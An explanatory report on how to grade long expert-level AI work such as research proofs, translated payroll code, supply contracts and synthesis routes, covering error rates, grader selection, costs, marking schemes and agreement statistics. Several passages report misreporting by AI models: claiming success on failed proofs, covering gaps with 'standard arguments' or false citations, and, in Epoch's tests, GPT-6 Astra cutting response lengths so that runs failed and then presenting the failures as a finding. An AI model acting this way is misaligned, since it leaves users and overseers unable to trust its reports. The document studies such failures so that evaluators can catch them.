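# Grading long, expert-level AI work: proofs, codebases, contracts and synthesis routes

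## Why long expert work is hard to grade

Grading finished expert work means deciding whether it is correct, or how good it is. Journals, law firms and engineering companies have always had to do this. The number of people who could produce such work used to limit how much there was to grade, but AI systems have largely removed that limit. They write proofs, programs, contracts and plans for making chemicals in minutes or hours, while the number of people who can judge the results grows slowly if at all. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) starts from this mismatch and adds that most AI output on hard problems is wrong.

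From here on, an *output* is the finished work being graded. An *expert grader* is someone qualified in the field who reads it and gives it a mark or a verdict.

### Four outputs and their readers

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. Each of its six problems asks for a complete written argument and is graded from 0 to 7 points. Former contestants and working mathematicians can grade these proofs quickly after some preparation. In *IMO 2024 and 2025*, the grader vEnhance (2025) recalls that the first draft of one problem's marking scheme took most of a day, and that reading the students' scripts then took from about three in the afternoon to one in the morning. The next year, there were about 100 scripts at vEnhance's table. Grading is much easier because every script answers the same question and because, on the two problems vEnhance graded,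 most correct solutions looked alike.

Grading research proofs takes a lot of specialist time. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on ten unpublished research problems. Thirty specialist referees graded 39 proofs of up to 12 pages each, with two or three referees per proof. The referees met for two days, which is roughly a day and a half of specialist time per proof.

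Suppose an AI system translates a company's entire payroll program from COBOL, a business language from around 1960, into Java. The judge has to be able to read both languages and know the pay rules, some of which may exist only in the old code. If the judge reads 300 lines an hour, reading 30,000 lines once takes 100 hours.

A supply contract between a manufacturer and a parts maker needs a commercial lawyer to check it. In *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers*, Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2024) timed people checking ten procurement contracts against a list of standard positions. Junior lawyers took 56 minutes per contract and outsourced reviewers took 201. Senior lawyers in the study took 43, according to Law360, a legal news service. A lawyer who must also look for what the contract leaves out presumably needs longer than one who only works through a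 list.

The last example is a *synthesis route* to a medicine, which is the sequence of reactions that turns commercially available chemicals into the drug molecule. An organic chemist judges it, preferably one who has run similar reactions. Reading a ten-step route might take an hour or two, but running it in a laboratory takes weeks. A typical flaw is a reagent that is meant to change one part of the molecule but also reacts with another.

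Grading sometimes takes nearly as much work as the task itself. According to *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025), a proficient lawyer needs over ten hours to summarise a complex court case, because the lawyer must go through tens to hundreds of filings. A grader has to go back to the same filings to check whether the summary omits something important.

### What length does to errors

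If each step of a 200-step proof independently has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 200 are right is 0.995^200, or about 37%. The proof therefore has about a 63% chance of containing at least one error, even though a reader who checked a single step at random would find it sound 199 times out of 200. For the whole proof to have a 90% chance of being sound, the error rate per step would have to fall to about one in 1,900.

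Spot checks do little to solve this problem. If the proof contains a single flaw, a reader who checks 20 of its 200 steps at random has a 10% chance of checking the flawed step. Even with five flaws, a random 20 steps will include at least one of them only about 41% of the time. When a reader checks 20 steps and finds no errors, the other 180 are as doubtful as before, so the chance that the proof contains an error drops only from 63% to 59%.

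Real errors are not independent, and they are probably not evenly spread. The referees for Abouzaid and colleagues repeatedly found AI proofs that detailed the routine parts meticulously and rushed the hardest ones, sometimes appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that does not contain the result. A random sample of steps from such a proof consists mostly of the careful, routine ones. A reader does better to check the hard parts directly, but it takes an expert to identify them.

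Reading is also slow because most of the effort goes into finding an error, and comparatively little into confirming it once someone has pointed to it. Nie and colleagues measured the difference with an AI model, scoring how well it separated good from bad on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.68 when judging whole solutions to research-level problems, and 0.90 when judging only whether one named error was real and serious. People may not show the same gap.

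### Work that one error ruins, and work that is better or worse

The arithmetic above matters most for proofs, because each step rests on earlier ones and one false step can leave the conclusion without support. A proof with 199 good steps and one bad one is not 99.5% proved, so averaging over the steps is no use in grading it.

Not every error is fatal. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI checking tool that found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven mathematics preprints from OpenAI, and experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions survived revision, and so far as anyone can tell, the theorems were correct even though the proofs as written were faulty. A grader therefore has to say in advance which errors count. Abouzaid and colleagues gave their referees a workable rule: an error is minor if the referee is so confident a competent mathematician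 could fix it that nobody would need to check the fix. Olympiad marks instead measure how far a student got, so a student can score 3 out of 7 without having proved anything.

The quality of a contract or a codebase varies by degree. One clumsy clause leaves the others in force, and a payroll program with a slow monthly report still pays people. A grader can therefore get a fair idea of the general standard from a random sample, such as 20 of a contract's 200 clauses. But competent people differ about what is better. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional tasks from many occupations, experts compared unlabelled pieces of work, taking over an hour per comparison. Two experts agreed 71% of the time.

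Some work falls on both sides of this division. A well-drafted contract that omits the limit on a supplier's liability may ruin the supplier, and a payroll program with tidy code still fails if it miscalculates tax for one class of employee. So graders need to judge both the general quality of the work and whether any single fault is serious enough to fail it. Synthesis routes need both judgements too. An impossible reaction stops the route as written, though a chemist may know a substitute, and some workable routes are shorter or cheaper than others.

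### Why polish misleads

A student who cannot solve a problem usually hands in work that looks unfinished, and readers learn to rely on that sign. It is unreliable for AI work, which can look finished even when it is wrong. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, graded AI solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They noted that human contestants typically know whether they have solved a problem, whereas the models almost always claimed success. Most of those models scored under 5%. Models have improved enormously since, but *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) still describes research-level proofs that present false mathematics in a rigorous and plausible structure.

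Outside mathematics, too, a grader who checks only whether a piece of work covers the expected points can overrate it. Ruan and colleagues tested 2025 models and found that outputs contained material for over 67% of the points experts required, but the best model scored only 26.8% when the content of those points also had to be correct.

Experiments on lay readers give similar but more mixed results. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in an AI model's answer even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates hard exam problems with AI answers, half of them wrong. Readers who saw only the answer accepted 57% of them, while readers who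 also saw an argument for the answer accepted 66%. But the share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest among readers who saw no argument, at 47%, compared with 44% among those who saw one. The argument therefore made readers accept more answers, but also helped them slightly in judging which were right. Showing arguments both for and against the answer lowered the share to 41% without raising acceptance. The groups had only 25 people each, and the participants could not solve the problems themselves, so these figures can't be assumed to hold for experts.

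Experts have a different weakness. They get tired or bored. In *Howzat?* (2024), expert judges compared pairs of hints for beginner programmers. They spent about 75 seconds on the first pair and around 20 on each later one. That was too little time to read most of the hints in full, although some hints were repeated and the judges may have recognised them. If attention slips that quickly on a few sentences, it may also slip when an expert grades a 40-page contract late in the afternoon.

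Checking only the final answer is quicker than grading the argument, but it can pass work whose argument is wrong or missing. The 2024 olympiad problem that vEnhance graded asks for the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a snail can cross a grid of hidden monsters. The answer, 3, is easy to guess, and the credit is for showing that three attempts suffice and two do not. On a set of inequality problems in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), one model gave the right answer 71.5% of the time but a fully sound argument only 6% of the time. That gap reflects the models of the time, and *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that it shrinks for the best and largest models. It still has to be measured for each new kind of task, which requires grading the arguments as well as the answers.

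### False passes and false fails

A grader or test can accept a faulty output, which is a *false pass*, or reject a sound one, which is a *false fail*. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between these errors. If 50 outputs in 1,000 are sound, a grader that rejects everything is right 95% of the time but is useless for finding the sound ones.

Suppose instead that a cheap grader screens the 1,000 before an expert reads what is left. It passes 10% of the faulty outputs, which is 95 of them, and fails 5% of the sound ones, which leaves 47 or 48. The expert now reads about three outputs for every sound one, where without the screen it would have been 20. Nie and colleagues give the general formula. If *p* is the share of outputs that are sound, *a* the false-pass rate among faulty outputs and *b* the false-fail rate among sound ones, then

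outputs read per sound output kept = 1 + (1 − *p*)*a* / (*p*(1 − *b*)).

When sound work is rare, *p* is small, and even a modest false-pass rate gives the expert a lot of unsound work to read. Whether a false pass or a false fail matters more depends on the use. Someone searching for a new theorem can tolerate some wasted reading but badly wants to avoid a false fail, since the discarded proof may have been the only good one. A company about to switch over its payroll system worries more about a false pass.

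### Four ways to judge an output

**Expert reading** is the only method that covers everything a client or a journal cares about, including whether the output answers the right question. Two aids make it quicker and more consistent. A *reference solution* is a known good answer that graders can compare with the output. A *marking scheme*, or rubric, lists what earns or loses credit, often with points attached. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, for an olympiad problem about polynomials: one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, two for each of three later steps, and at most five in total if the proof of the last step is flawed. They told their graders to use such schemes as a guide and to credit valid routes that the scheme did not foresee. Expert reading is slow and expensive, and it produces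 false passes. Nie and colleagues found errors in published research papers, and the original authors confirmed those errors.

**Automatic tests** run without a human reader. They compare a final answer with the known one, or run a program on chosen inputs and check the output. A failure is strong evidence of a fault if the test itself is right, but a pass covers only the cases it tested. The translated payroll program may reproduce every payslip from last year and still miscalculate pay for an employee who starts parental leave halfway through a month, if nobody did so last year.

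**An AI judge** is an AI model that grades an output in place of a person or alongside one. It is cheap, reads every line, and can comment on things that tests can't check, but its verdict is an opinion, and someone has to measure how often it is wrong. In *QED* (2026), a paper on an AI system for writing proofs, the AI judge accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts confirmed all 17. With a sample that small, the true share of faulty proofs among those it accepts could still be as high as 16% (the usual 95% limit). The result also doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were sound. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a repaired proof in which three AI reviews found no errors, but another AI tool then found one that broke the proof.

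**A decisive check** settles a question by something other than opinion. Not every kind of output has one.

| Output | Automatic test | Decisive check |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proof | Compare the final answer, if there is one | Formal proof |
| Translated payroll program | Run old and new programs on the same records | None in practice for the whole program |
| Supply contract | Look for undefined terms and broken cross-references | None |
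| Synthesis route | Confirm that the starting materials are on sale and the atoms balance | Laboratory run |

A *formal proof* is written in a language, such as Lean, that lets a computer check every step. This removes the problem of checking the 200 steps. As Kallel and El Louadi (2026) stress in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, the formal statement may still not mean what mathematicians meant by the question, so a specialist has to read it. A failed check is much weaker evidence than a successful one because, as Petrov and colleagues point out, a minor error can make a mostly correct argument fail.

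A laboratory run is lopsided in the same way. If it produces the right molecule, the route works, at least at that scale and for that chemist, though a route half as long might exist. If it fails, the route may be wrong, or the solvent may have been damp. For the supply contract, the closest thing to a decisive check is a court ruling, which comes only after a dispute between the parties and usually covers only a clause or two.

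## Finding qualified graders and working out the cost

Few outputs can be checked decisively at an affordable price, so most evaluations depend on expert readers. The evaluator has to find readers who will recognise faults, then pay for enough of their time, and finding them is often the harder part.

### Who is qualified

Credentials are the easiest thing to check. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, OpenAI's experts for GDPval had at least four years' experience in their occupations and 14 on average. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI models on open-ended questions of Chinese law, used legal practitioners and doctoral students who had all passed the national qualifying examination.

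Requirements like these keep out people who plainly can't do the job, but they are broad. A lawyer can pass the examination and never negotiate a supply contract. A mathematician from a neighbouring field may accept a "standard argument" in an AI proof, while someone who uses that argument every month knows when it fails. Recent practice matters too, because law and software change. A lawyer who last drafted a supply contract ten years ago may approve a clause that courts have since stopped enforcing. It helps to ask candidates what similar work they have done in the past two years, and how much.

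The most direct evidence of grading ability comes from a trial in which candidates grade outputs with known faults. The trial has to be long enough to tell good graders from lucky ones. If it contains ten faulty proofs and candidates must catch at least seven, someone who catches 80% of such faults in the long run will pass 88% of the time, and someone who catches half of them will pass 17% of the time. With only four faulty proofs and a pass mark of three, the weaker candidate will pass 31% of the time.

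The trial should also include sound proofs, because a candidate who rejected everything would catch all ten faults. Candidates should also say where each fault is and why it matters, because they can correctly fail a proof for a mistaken reason. The best trial material is earlier AI work in which specialists have confirmed a real error. Planting an error in a sound proof takes less work, but a planted error, such as a changed sign, may be much easier to spot than the mistakes AI systems actually make.

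Candidates can also have an AI model do the trial and submit its verdicts as their own. An evaluator who doesn't ask about this may pay expert fees for AI grading.

### When a grader should abstain

Even a well-chosen grader will meet outputs, or parts of outputs, that they aren't qualified to judge. If the form offers only "pass" and "fail", the grader has to guess. Suppose a grader can judge 30 of 40 proofs with 90% accuracy and would do no better than chance on the rest. If the grader has to give a verdict on all 40, their overall accuracy falls to 80%, and nobody can tell afterwards which ten verdicts were guesses. If the grader abstains on those ten, the evaluator can send them to someone else.

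Graders should not lose money by abstaining when they are still unsure after an hour's reading, so it is safer to pay them for their time than per verdict. It also helps to let them abstain on only part of the work. For example, a referee might vouch for everything in a proof except one lemma that uses an unfamiliar technique.

If a specialist knows the field well and still can't follow the argument, the writing may be at fault. The evaluator should decide before grading starts whether an unclear output fails, and how long a grader must try to understand it first.

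The results have to include unresolved abstentions. If 120 of 200 proofs pass, 50 fail and the graders abstain on 30, the true pass rate is between 60% and 75%, assuming the other verdicts are right. Dropping the 30 gives 71%, which will be too high if graders abstained mostly on long, convoluted proofs that were more likely to be wrong.

### When the developer chooses the graders

A developer that grades its own system can influence the result without anyone lying, by choosing sympathetic experts, picking tasks that suit its model, or publishing only the rounds that went well.

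In November 2026, physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of its AI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind much of particle physics. Linford (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that the 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased. Who appointed the physicists doesn't affect the computer's check of the steps, but it could affect their own judgement, particularly on whether the formal statement matches the question as physicists understand it. Outsiders had no written proof to check that judgement against.

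It helps to hide the source of each output from graders, as GDPval did. OpenAI ran that test, yet Transformer reports that a competitor's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, came very close to human performance in nearly every sector. But blinding protects only the verdicts, and OpenAI still controlled the choice of occupations and tasks.

LexRubric has a milder conflict of interest. Two of its authors work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and the AI judge was a Qwen model. Qwen models came second and third of the 18 tested. Chen and colleagues repeated the ranking with three judges from other companies, and each new ranking agreed with the original on at least 98.7% of model pairs, so a simple bias towards Qwen models is unlikely.

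Graders also have interests that can bias their verdicts. A contract lawyer may be reluctant to admit that a machine drafts well, and a mathematician may be collaborating with the developer on another project. Asking graders about these interests takes little effort, but having an outside body choose the graders and publish the graded outputs protects much better against bias, because other specialists can then challenge the verdicts.

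### What expert grading costs

Evaluators seldom publish what they pay, so LexRubric's figures are useful. Chen and colleagues paid each expert $44.1 to $73.5 per item, depending on difficulty. Three experts worked on each of 872 items, and the total was about $154,000, or $177 per item. This paid for a reference answer and a marking scheme for each question, but not for any grading. The marking schemes have 19 criteria on average, each worth between −10 and 10 points. After the team removed items that still failed to separate strong models from weak ones, 649 were left, so each usable item cost around $240.

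The grading itself cost only about $221. To test the AI judge, three experts scored six models' answers to 50 items, at roughly $1.50 per item per expert. If each expert scored all six answers, that is 25 cents an answer. At $15 an hour, 25 cents pays for one minute, and the expert would have to decide about 19 yes-or-no criteria in that time. A detailed marking scheme makes grading faster, but a budget for careful reading of a proof or contract should be higher than this.

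Most of LexRubric's cost is fixed. The AI judge, which matched the experts on 79% of criteria, graded 18 models on 649 items, so the $154,000 comes to about $13 per graded answer and falls with every model added. Expert reading has no such saving, because each new model brings a new pile of outputs. Its cost is

cost = outputs × graders per output × hours per output × hourly rate.

Suppose an evaluator has 200 proofs from one model, and two graders each spend 45 minutes reading each proof at $100 an hour. The cost is 200 × 2 × 0.75 × $100 = $30,000. A realistic budget also includes the trial, the marking schemes and a third reader when the first two disagree. The figures below are also illustrative and assume that each proof answers a different problem.

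| Item | Calculation | Cost | Repeats for each model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readings of each proof | 200 × 2 × 0.75 h × $100 | $30,000 | Yes |
| Third reading where graders disagree | 50 × 0.75 h × $100 | $3,750 | Yes |
| Trial for ten candidates | 10 × 15 proofs × 0.75 h × $100 | $11,250 | No |
| Marking schemes | 200 × 2 h × $100 | $40,000 | No |

The first model costs $85,000 and each later one $33,750, so comparing six models costs about $254,000.

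The number of hours is the easiest figure to get wrong. In the study by Abouzaid and colleagues, each research proof took a day and a half to grade. At $100 an hour and eight hours a day, that would cost $1,200, compared with $150 per proof in the example above. QEDBench, a test of how well AI models grade mathematical proofs, needed about 1,000 hours of human grading, which would cost $100,000 at the same rate. The publication Transformer calls an evaluation like GDPval, with its hour-long comparisons, prohibitively expensive for almost anyone without OpenAI's money. OpenAI released an automated grader but does not consider it a full substitute for the experts.

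Allowing time for only one reading may also not be enough. In *Eight reports, one bar*, Schipper (2026) describes judging eight technical reports for a competition whose organisers allowed 20 to 30 minutes for each. Schipper read seven in one evening and found the estimate about right, but a script for checking the scores showed that Schipper's standard had slipped by three quarters of a level during the reading. Catching this requires rereading some of the early reports. In the illustrative budget, rereading one proof in ten would add $3,000.

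### Too few readers at any price

In a narrow field, an evaluator may be unable to get enough grading hours at any price. Suppose 120 people have published in a speciality in the past three years. If a tenth of them have ties to the developer and one in five of the rest agrees to help, the evaluator has about 22 graders. At ten hours each, they offer about 220 hours, but the 200 proofs above need 300. These numbers are invented, but an evaluator can make the same estimate for a real field in an afternoon, and should do so before promising a result. COBOL specialists, for example, are known to be scarce.

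In theoretical computer science, the amount of work to review has grown suddenly. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. Its public list for 2027 has 1,665. The programme committee has 99 members. If every paper needed three reviews and the committee wrote them all, each member's share would rise from about 24 reviews to about 50. Outside reviewers write some of the reviews, but they come from the same community.

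The committee had expected something like this. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* predicts 1,200 to 1,600 submissions or more, and blames AI tools that let people write papers on important problems without understanding them. The new rules, which the committee describes as experiments, move some of the work of checking from reviewers to authors:

- No author may appear on more than five submissions.
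- Authors give their names, and the papers are public. The committee hopes that this will discourage unfinished drafts. Named authors also make it easier to find reviewers without conflicts of interest.
- Every paper needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author, visible on screen, explains the work. A paper without one counts as withdrawn.
- Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose how. Reviewers should use it to support their own judgement, and each review will include a section on how the reviewer used it.

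The video is the most interesting of these because an author who understands a proof can record a plain talk in an afternoon, while one who doesn't may need weeks to learn it. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos; at 25 minutes each, all 1,665 would take almost 700 hours. But STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow a reviewer to reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering its technical merits. This saves a lot of reading but can fail correct proofs because their talks are bad. That may be reasonable for a conference, which also wants speakers who can answer questions, but it isn't for someone who only wants to know whether a proof is correct.

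Caps have a less certain effect, because a limit on each author does little when the number of authors is growing. STOC's submissions doubled despite the limit of five, though there might have been more without it. For its 2027 meeting, ICLR, a machine-learning conference, limited authors to 20 papers each and newcomers to one. By STOC's count, it still received 60,000 submissions, three times as many as the year before.

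A cap is easier to enforce for an evaluator of AI systems. The evaluator can accept one output per problem from each developer, which leaves the developer to sift out the failed attempts. The evaluator can also ask for a named person who has read the output and will answer questions about it. STOC's *Call for Papers* similarly requires every listed author to be human and responsible for the submission. Another option is to help submitters find their own mistakes. Before the deadline for the 2026 conference, STOC's *Automated Pre-Submission Feedback* programme offered authors comments from a tool based on Google's Gemini model.

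### Grading by the people who own the work

An organisation can avoid much of the search for graders by testing AI on its own work, because its staff already know what a good result looks like and have probably rejected bad ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has done this in its Epoch Automation Reports.

In the October 2026 round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much context as a new employee, with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt at each task without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The marking schemes list what Epoch would require of an employee, so a score of 100% means that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

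The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn that this doesn't mean the work is 65% of the way to being automated, since the models may have been earning the easier points. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these outputs if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped the length of the tested models' responses so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A grader who only checked that the report contained a clear finding could have given it credit.

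The next round, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six newer models on real Epoch work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of benchmark results. A top place in the cheaper tests therefore did not guarantee that a model could take over the work.

Eleven tasks from one small research group provide little evidence about law or chemistry, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that such an evaluation takes more work than most benchmarks. They removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Removing solved tasks makes the average score understate how much of the work AI can already do. Staff may also recognise a colleague's style or have feelings about a system that could replace them. A law firm using this method could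 reduce both problems by removing names and mixing in contracts drafted by its own lawyers.

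## Writing a marking scheme and testing whether experts agree

Two qualified lawyers can read the same supply contract carefully and still give it different marks. One may care most about the liability clause, the other about whether a busy manager could follow the wording. A marking scheme settles these priorities before grading starts, so the mark depends less on who reads the work.

### Pass or fail, points and checklists

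In the simplest scheme, graders give one verdict, pass or fail. This suits work that a single error ruins, and it matches the decision a journal or client has to make. Graders may set different standards for a pass, though, unless the scheme defines one, as Abouzaid and colleagues did with their rule on minor errors. A single verdict also discards a lot of information. If one AI system passes on 50 of 100 proofs and another on 60, the difference could easily be luck, whereas partial marks might distinguish the two systems.

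A marking scheme can use points to give partial credit. A grader can give one overall mark, which is quick, or mark separate criteria and add them up, which takes longer but shows where the work gained or lost marks. For *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, experts wrote criteria worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for mistakes such as incorrect facts. Each criterion had to be a yes-or-no statement about one thing. However, points earned on minor criteria can offset a serious mistake. If a clear summary and a tidy layout earn 3 points each, they make up for a wrong tax calculation worth 6, even though no client would accept that error.

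A checklist lists what the work must contain, usually with equal credit for each item. Ruan and colleagues used one for each of the 11 tasks in ExpertLongBench, which come from nine domains, including law, chemistry and medicine. The outputs can exceed 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 English words. Experts wrote or checked every checklist. The one for summarising court cases took over ten hours, but it serves all 100 cases in that task.

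ExpertLongBench also has an expert's reference solution for each case. For every item on the list, such as the remedy the plaintiff wants, an AI model extracts the relevant content from the output, and an AI judge compares it with the reference. An output that names the wrong remedy therefore gets no credit for that item, whereas a checklist alone could reward it for discussing a remedy at all. When models summarised companies' environmental and social reports, covering more of the list was associated with lower scores once correctness counted. But comparing with a reference can penalise a true detail that the reference leaves out, and a fault that falls outside the list does not lower the score.

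### Weighted trees of criteria

Long lists need structure, or the most numerous items will dominate the score. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, uses a tree for each paper. The tree divides the whole task into the paper's main contributions, then into smaller parts, until each end point is a pass-or-fail requirement that an expert could check in under 15 minutes. Graders mark only the end points, 8,316 in all, and each larger part's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it.

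A tree for the payroll program might give weight 3 to correct pay, 1 to correct reports and 1 to readable code. If the program passes two of three equally weighted tests of pay, passes on reports and fails on readability, its score is

(3 × 2/3 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 5 = 60%.

In a weighted tree, adding 50 more tests of the reports would not change how much the reports count toward the score. In one PaperBench tree, 1,815 of the 1,963 end points check only that some code ran. On a flat checklist that gave every item equal credit, those checks would make up 92% of the score.

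Each tree took several weeks to write with an author of the paper, and grading a single attempt by hand took tens of hours. The weights are a matter of judgement, and Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other versions of their trees would be just as valid. A score of 60% therefore means 60% under one particular set of weights. Later requirements often depend on earlier ones, but the trees don't record these dependencies, so a grader can't tell from the tree which later marks an attempt should lose when it fails an early requirement.

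### Comparing two outputs blind

A grader can also compare two outputs and say which is better, without giving either a mark. Nobody then has to decide in advance how much accuracy should count relative to layout.

*GDPval* used this method on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. A professional from the relevant occupation saw the request, any attached files, and unlabelled work by AI models and a human expert, then ranked the work and explained why. Graders rated each AI output as better than, as good as or worse than the human's, according to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025). OpenAI ran each model three times per task and had three graders judge each result, for 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour, so grading one model takes roughly 2,000 hours. A grader's first comparison on a task took longer, 109 minutes on average.

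The 71% agreement between experts counts a tie against a win or a loss as half an agreement. By the same measure, OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. The gap is wider than it looks because random grading would produce 50% agreement, which the experts beat by 21 points and the grader by 16. The grader is based on GPT-5 and agreed less with experts when judging work by strong OpenAI models, possibly because AI models tend to favour their own work. OpenAI also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because this method couldn't grade them, for reasons such as needing internet access or programming languages that the grader couldn't run.

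OpenAI blinded graders by removing model names from the files but didn't change the style, so graders may still have recognised some models. OpenAI's models used many long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. An evaluator can check how well blinding worked by asking graders, after they give their verdicts, to guess where each output came from.

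A comparison also doesn't show whether the better output is good enough, or whether the worse one is useless. OpenAI asked other experts to rate work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's. They judged it unfit for use in about 29% of ratings, including 3% in which they judged it catastrophic. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and in 23% of ratings the expert thought the model's work was better than the human's.

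The best model in the original test, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in 47.6% of comparisons. The figure for the top model in the 2026 update to *GDPval* was about 74%. Readers should check which measure a developer reports. OpenAI's announcement of a newer model, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), gives results on a related test, GDPval-AA, as Elo ratings. The Elo scale comes from chess and ranks players by their results against each other, so the model's rating of 1,748 can't be read as a share of wins against human professionals.

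### How marking schemes go wrong

A scheme with overlapping criteria counts the same fault more than once. A contract with no limit on the supplier's liability might lose marks under "limits liability", "protects the supplier from large claims" and "allocates risk fairly". In *DOGBENCH*, a test of AI-written software documentation, Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) tried merging overlapping criteria, but kept them separate because merging sometimes lost important distinctions. Putting such criteria on one branch of a weighted tree would keep the distinctions and still limit the total marks lost across them.

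Merged criteria distort scores in another way. Suppose a criterion gives 6 points for "at least one of" three warning signs. An answer with one sign gets all 6 points, but it would get only 2 if each sign were a separate 2-point criterion. If the criterion requires "all of" the signs, an answer with two gets nothing, but it would get 4 under separate criteria. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, split such criteria in a medical test and had the same AI judge regrade the same answers. Splitting "at least one" criteria lowered the affected scores by 8 to 16 points, and splitting "all" criteria raised scores by 19. The order of the six models stayed the same. The wording of criteria therefore matters more for deciding whether a system is good enough than for deciding which system is best. Splitting isn't always right, though, since one warning sign may be all a patient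 needs to hear.

Bad weights can let an output fail on the most important point and still score well. A contract that meets 19 of 20 equally weighted criteria scores 95%, even if it lacks the liability clause. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, report that 10 of 48 expert-written schemes gave more weight to the less essential criteria. However, an AI model simulating a panel of experts judged which criteria were essential, so real experts might defend some of those weights.

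Liu and colleagues limit the damage with a cap. Their schemes list requirements, some of which apply only in certain conditions, and prohibited faults, such as inventing a command that doesn't exist. The score is

100 × (requirements met − prohibited faults found) / requirements that apply,

with a minimum of 0, and a maximum of 60 if the work fails any criterion marked as critical. Under this rule the contract above would drop from 95 to 60. The figure of 60 is a policy choice, and a client who would never sign such a contract might prefer 0.

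No marking scheme covers every possible fault. Liu and colleagues looked for gaps in a draft scheme by comparing several anonymous outputs side by side and asking whether each difference the scheme missed would matter to a reader. Graders also need a space on the form for serious faults that no criterion covers. If they use it, the evaluator should add the fault to the scheme and check for it in the outputs already graded.

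The opposite mistake is to penalise a valid approach that nobody expected. Criteria avoid this best when they describe the result and leave the method open. One criterion in DoGBench requires a link between two pages and accepts any form of link that works, although the scheme gives a conventional example. Similarity to a reference solution is a poor substitute for such criteria, partly because references contain mistakes. Liu and colleagues found serious faults in documentation that software projects' human maintainers had already approved. One page, which scored 44 out of 100, gave instructions for storing a password in one part of a system and running the program that needed it in another, where the program couldn't read it.

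AI models can suggest flaws in a marking scheme, but so far they are unreliable at it. Aich and colleagues planted flaws in good schemes and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the flaw or say there was none. It was right 57% of the time, and it recognised only 18% of the sound schemes as sound. Five AI models in Dixit and Hosseini's study disagreed widely about which criteria were flawed. An evaluator can use a model's list of suspected flaws to reread the scheme, but should expect to reject many of them.

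### Measuring agreement

The plainest measure of agreement is the share of outputs on which two graders give the same verdict. It can be high merely because most outputs pass. Suppose two graders read the same 100 outputs:

| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A passes | 70 | 10 |
| Grader A fails | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 of the 100. But each grader passes 80% of the outputs. If they had handed out verdicts at random in those proportions, they would both have passed 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of outputs and both failed 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance alone would produce 68% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) traces to a paper of 1960, is the share of the remaining possible agreement that the graders achieved:

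kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

Kappa is 1 when graders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. The low value here matters in practice because grader B confirmed only half of the 20 failures that grader A found. If the graders had both passed 40 outputs, both failed 40 and disagreed on the other 20, with each grader failing 10 of those, raw agreement would still be 80%, but kappa would be 0.6.

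Correcting for chance can greatly lower measured agreement in real grading. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians agreed on 80% to 89% of answers, but kappa was only 0.56 to 0.66. The gap was widest for two weak AI models that rarely gave a correct answer. The gap was more extreme in *Exposía* (2026), in which pairs of instructors graded students' research proposals. Their agreement on form and structure was 0.97 out of 1 before correcting for chance and 0.33 after, because nearly all the proposals got the same marks.

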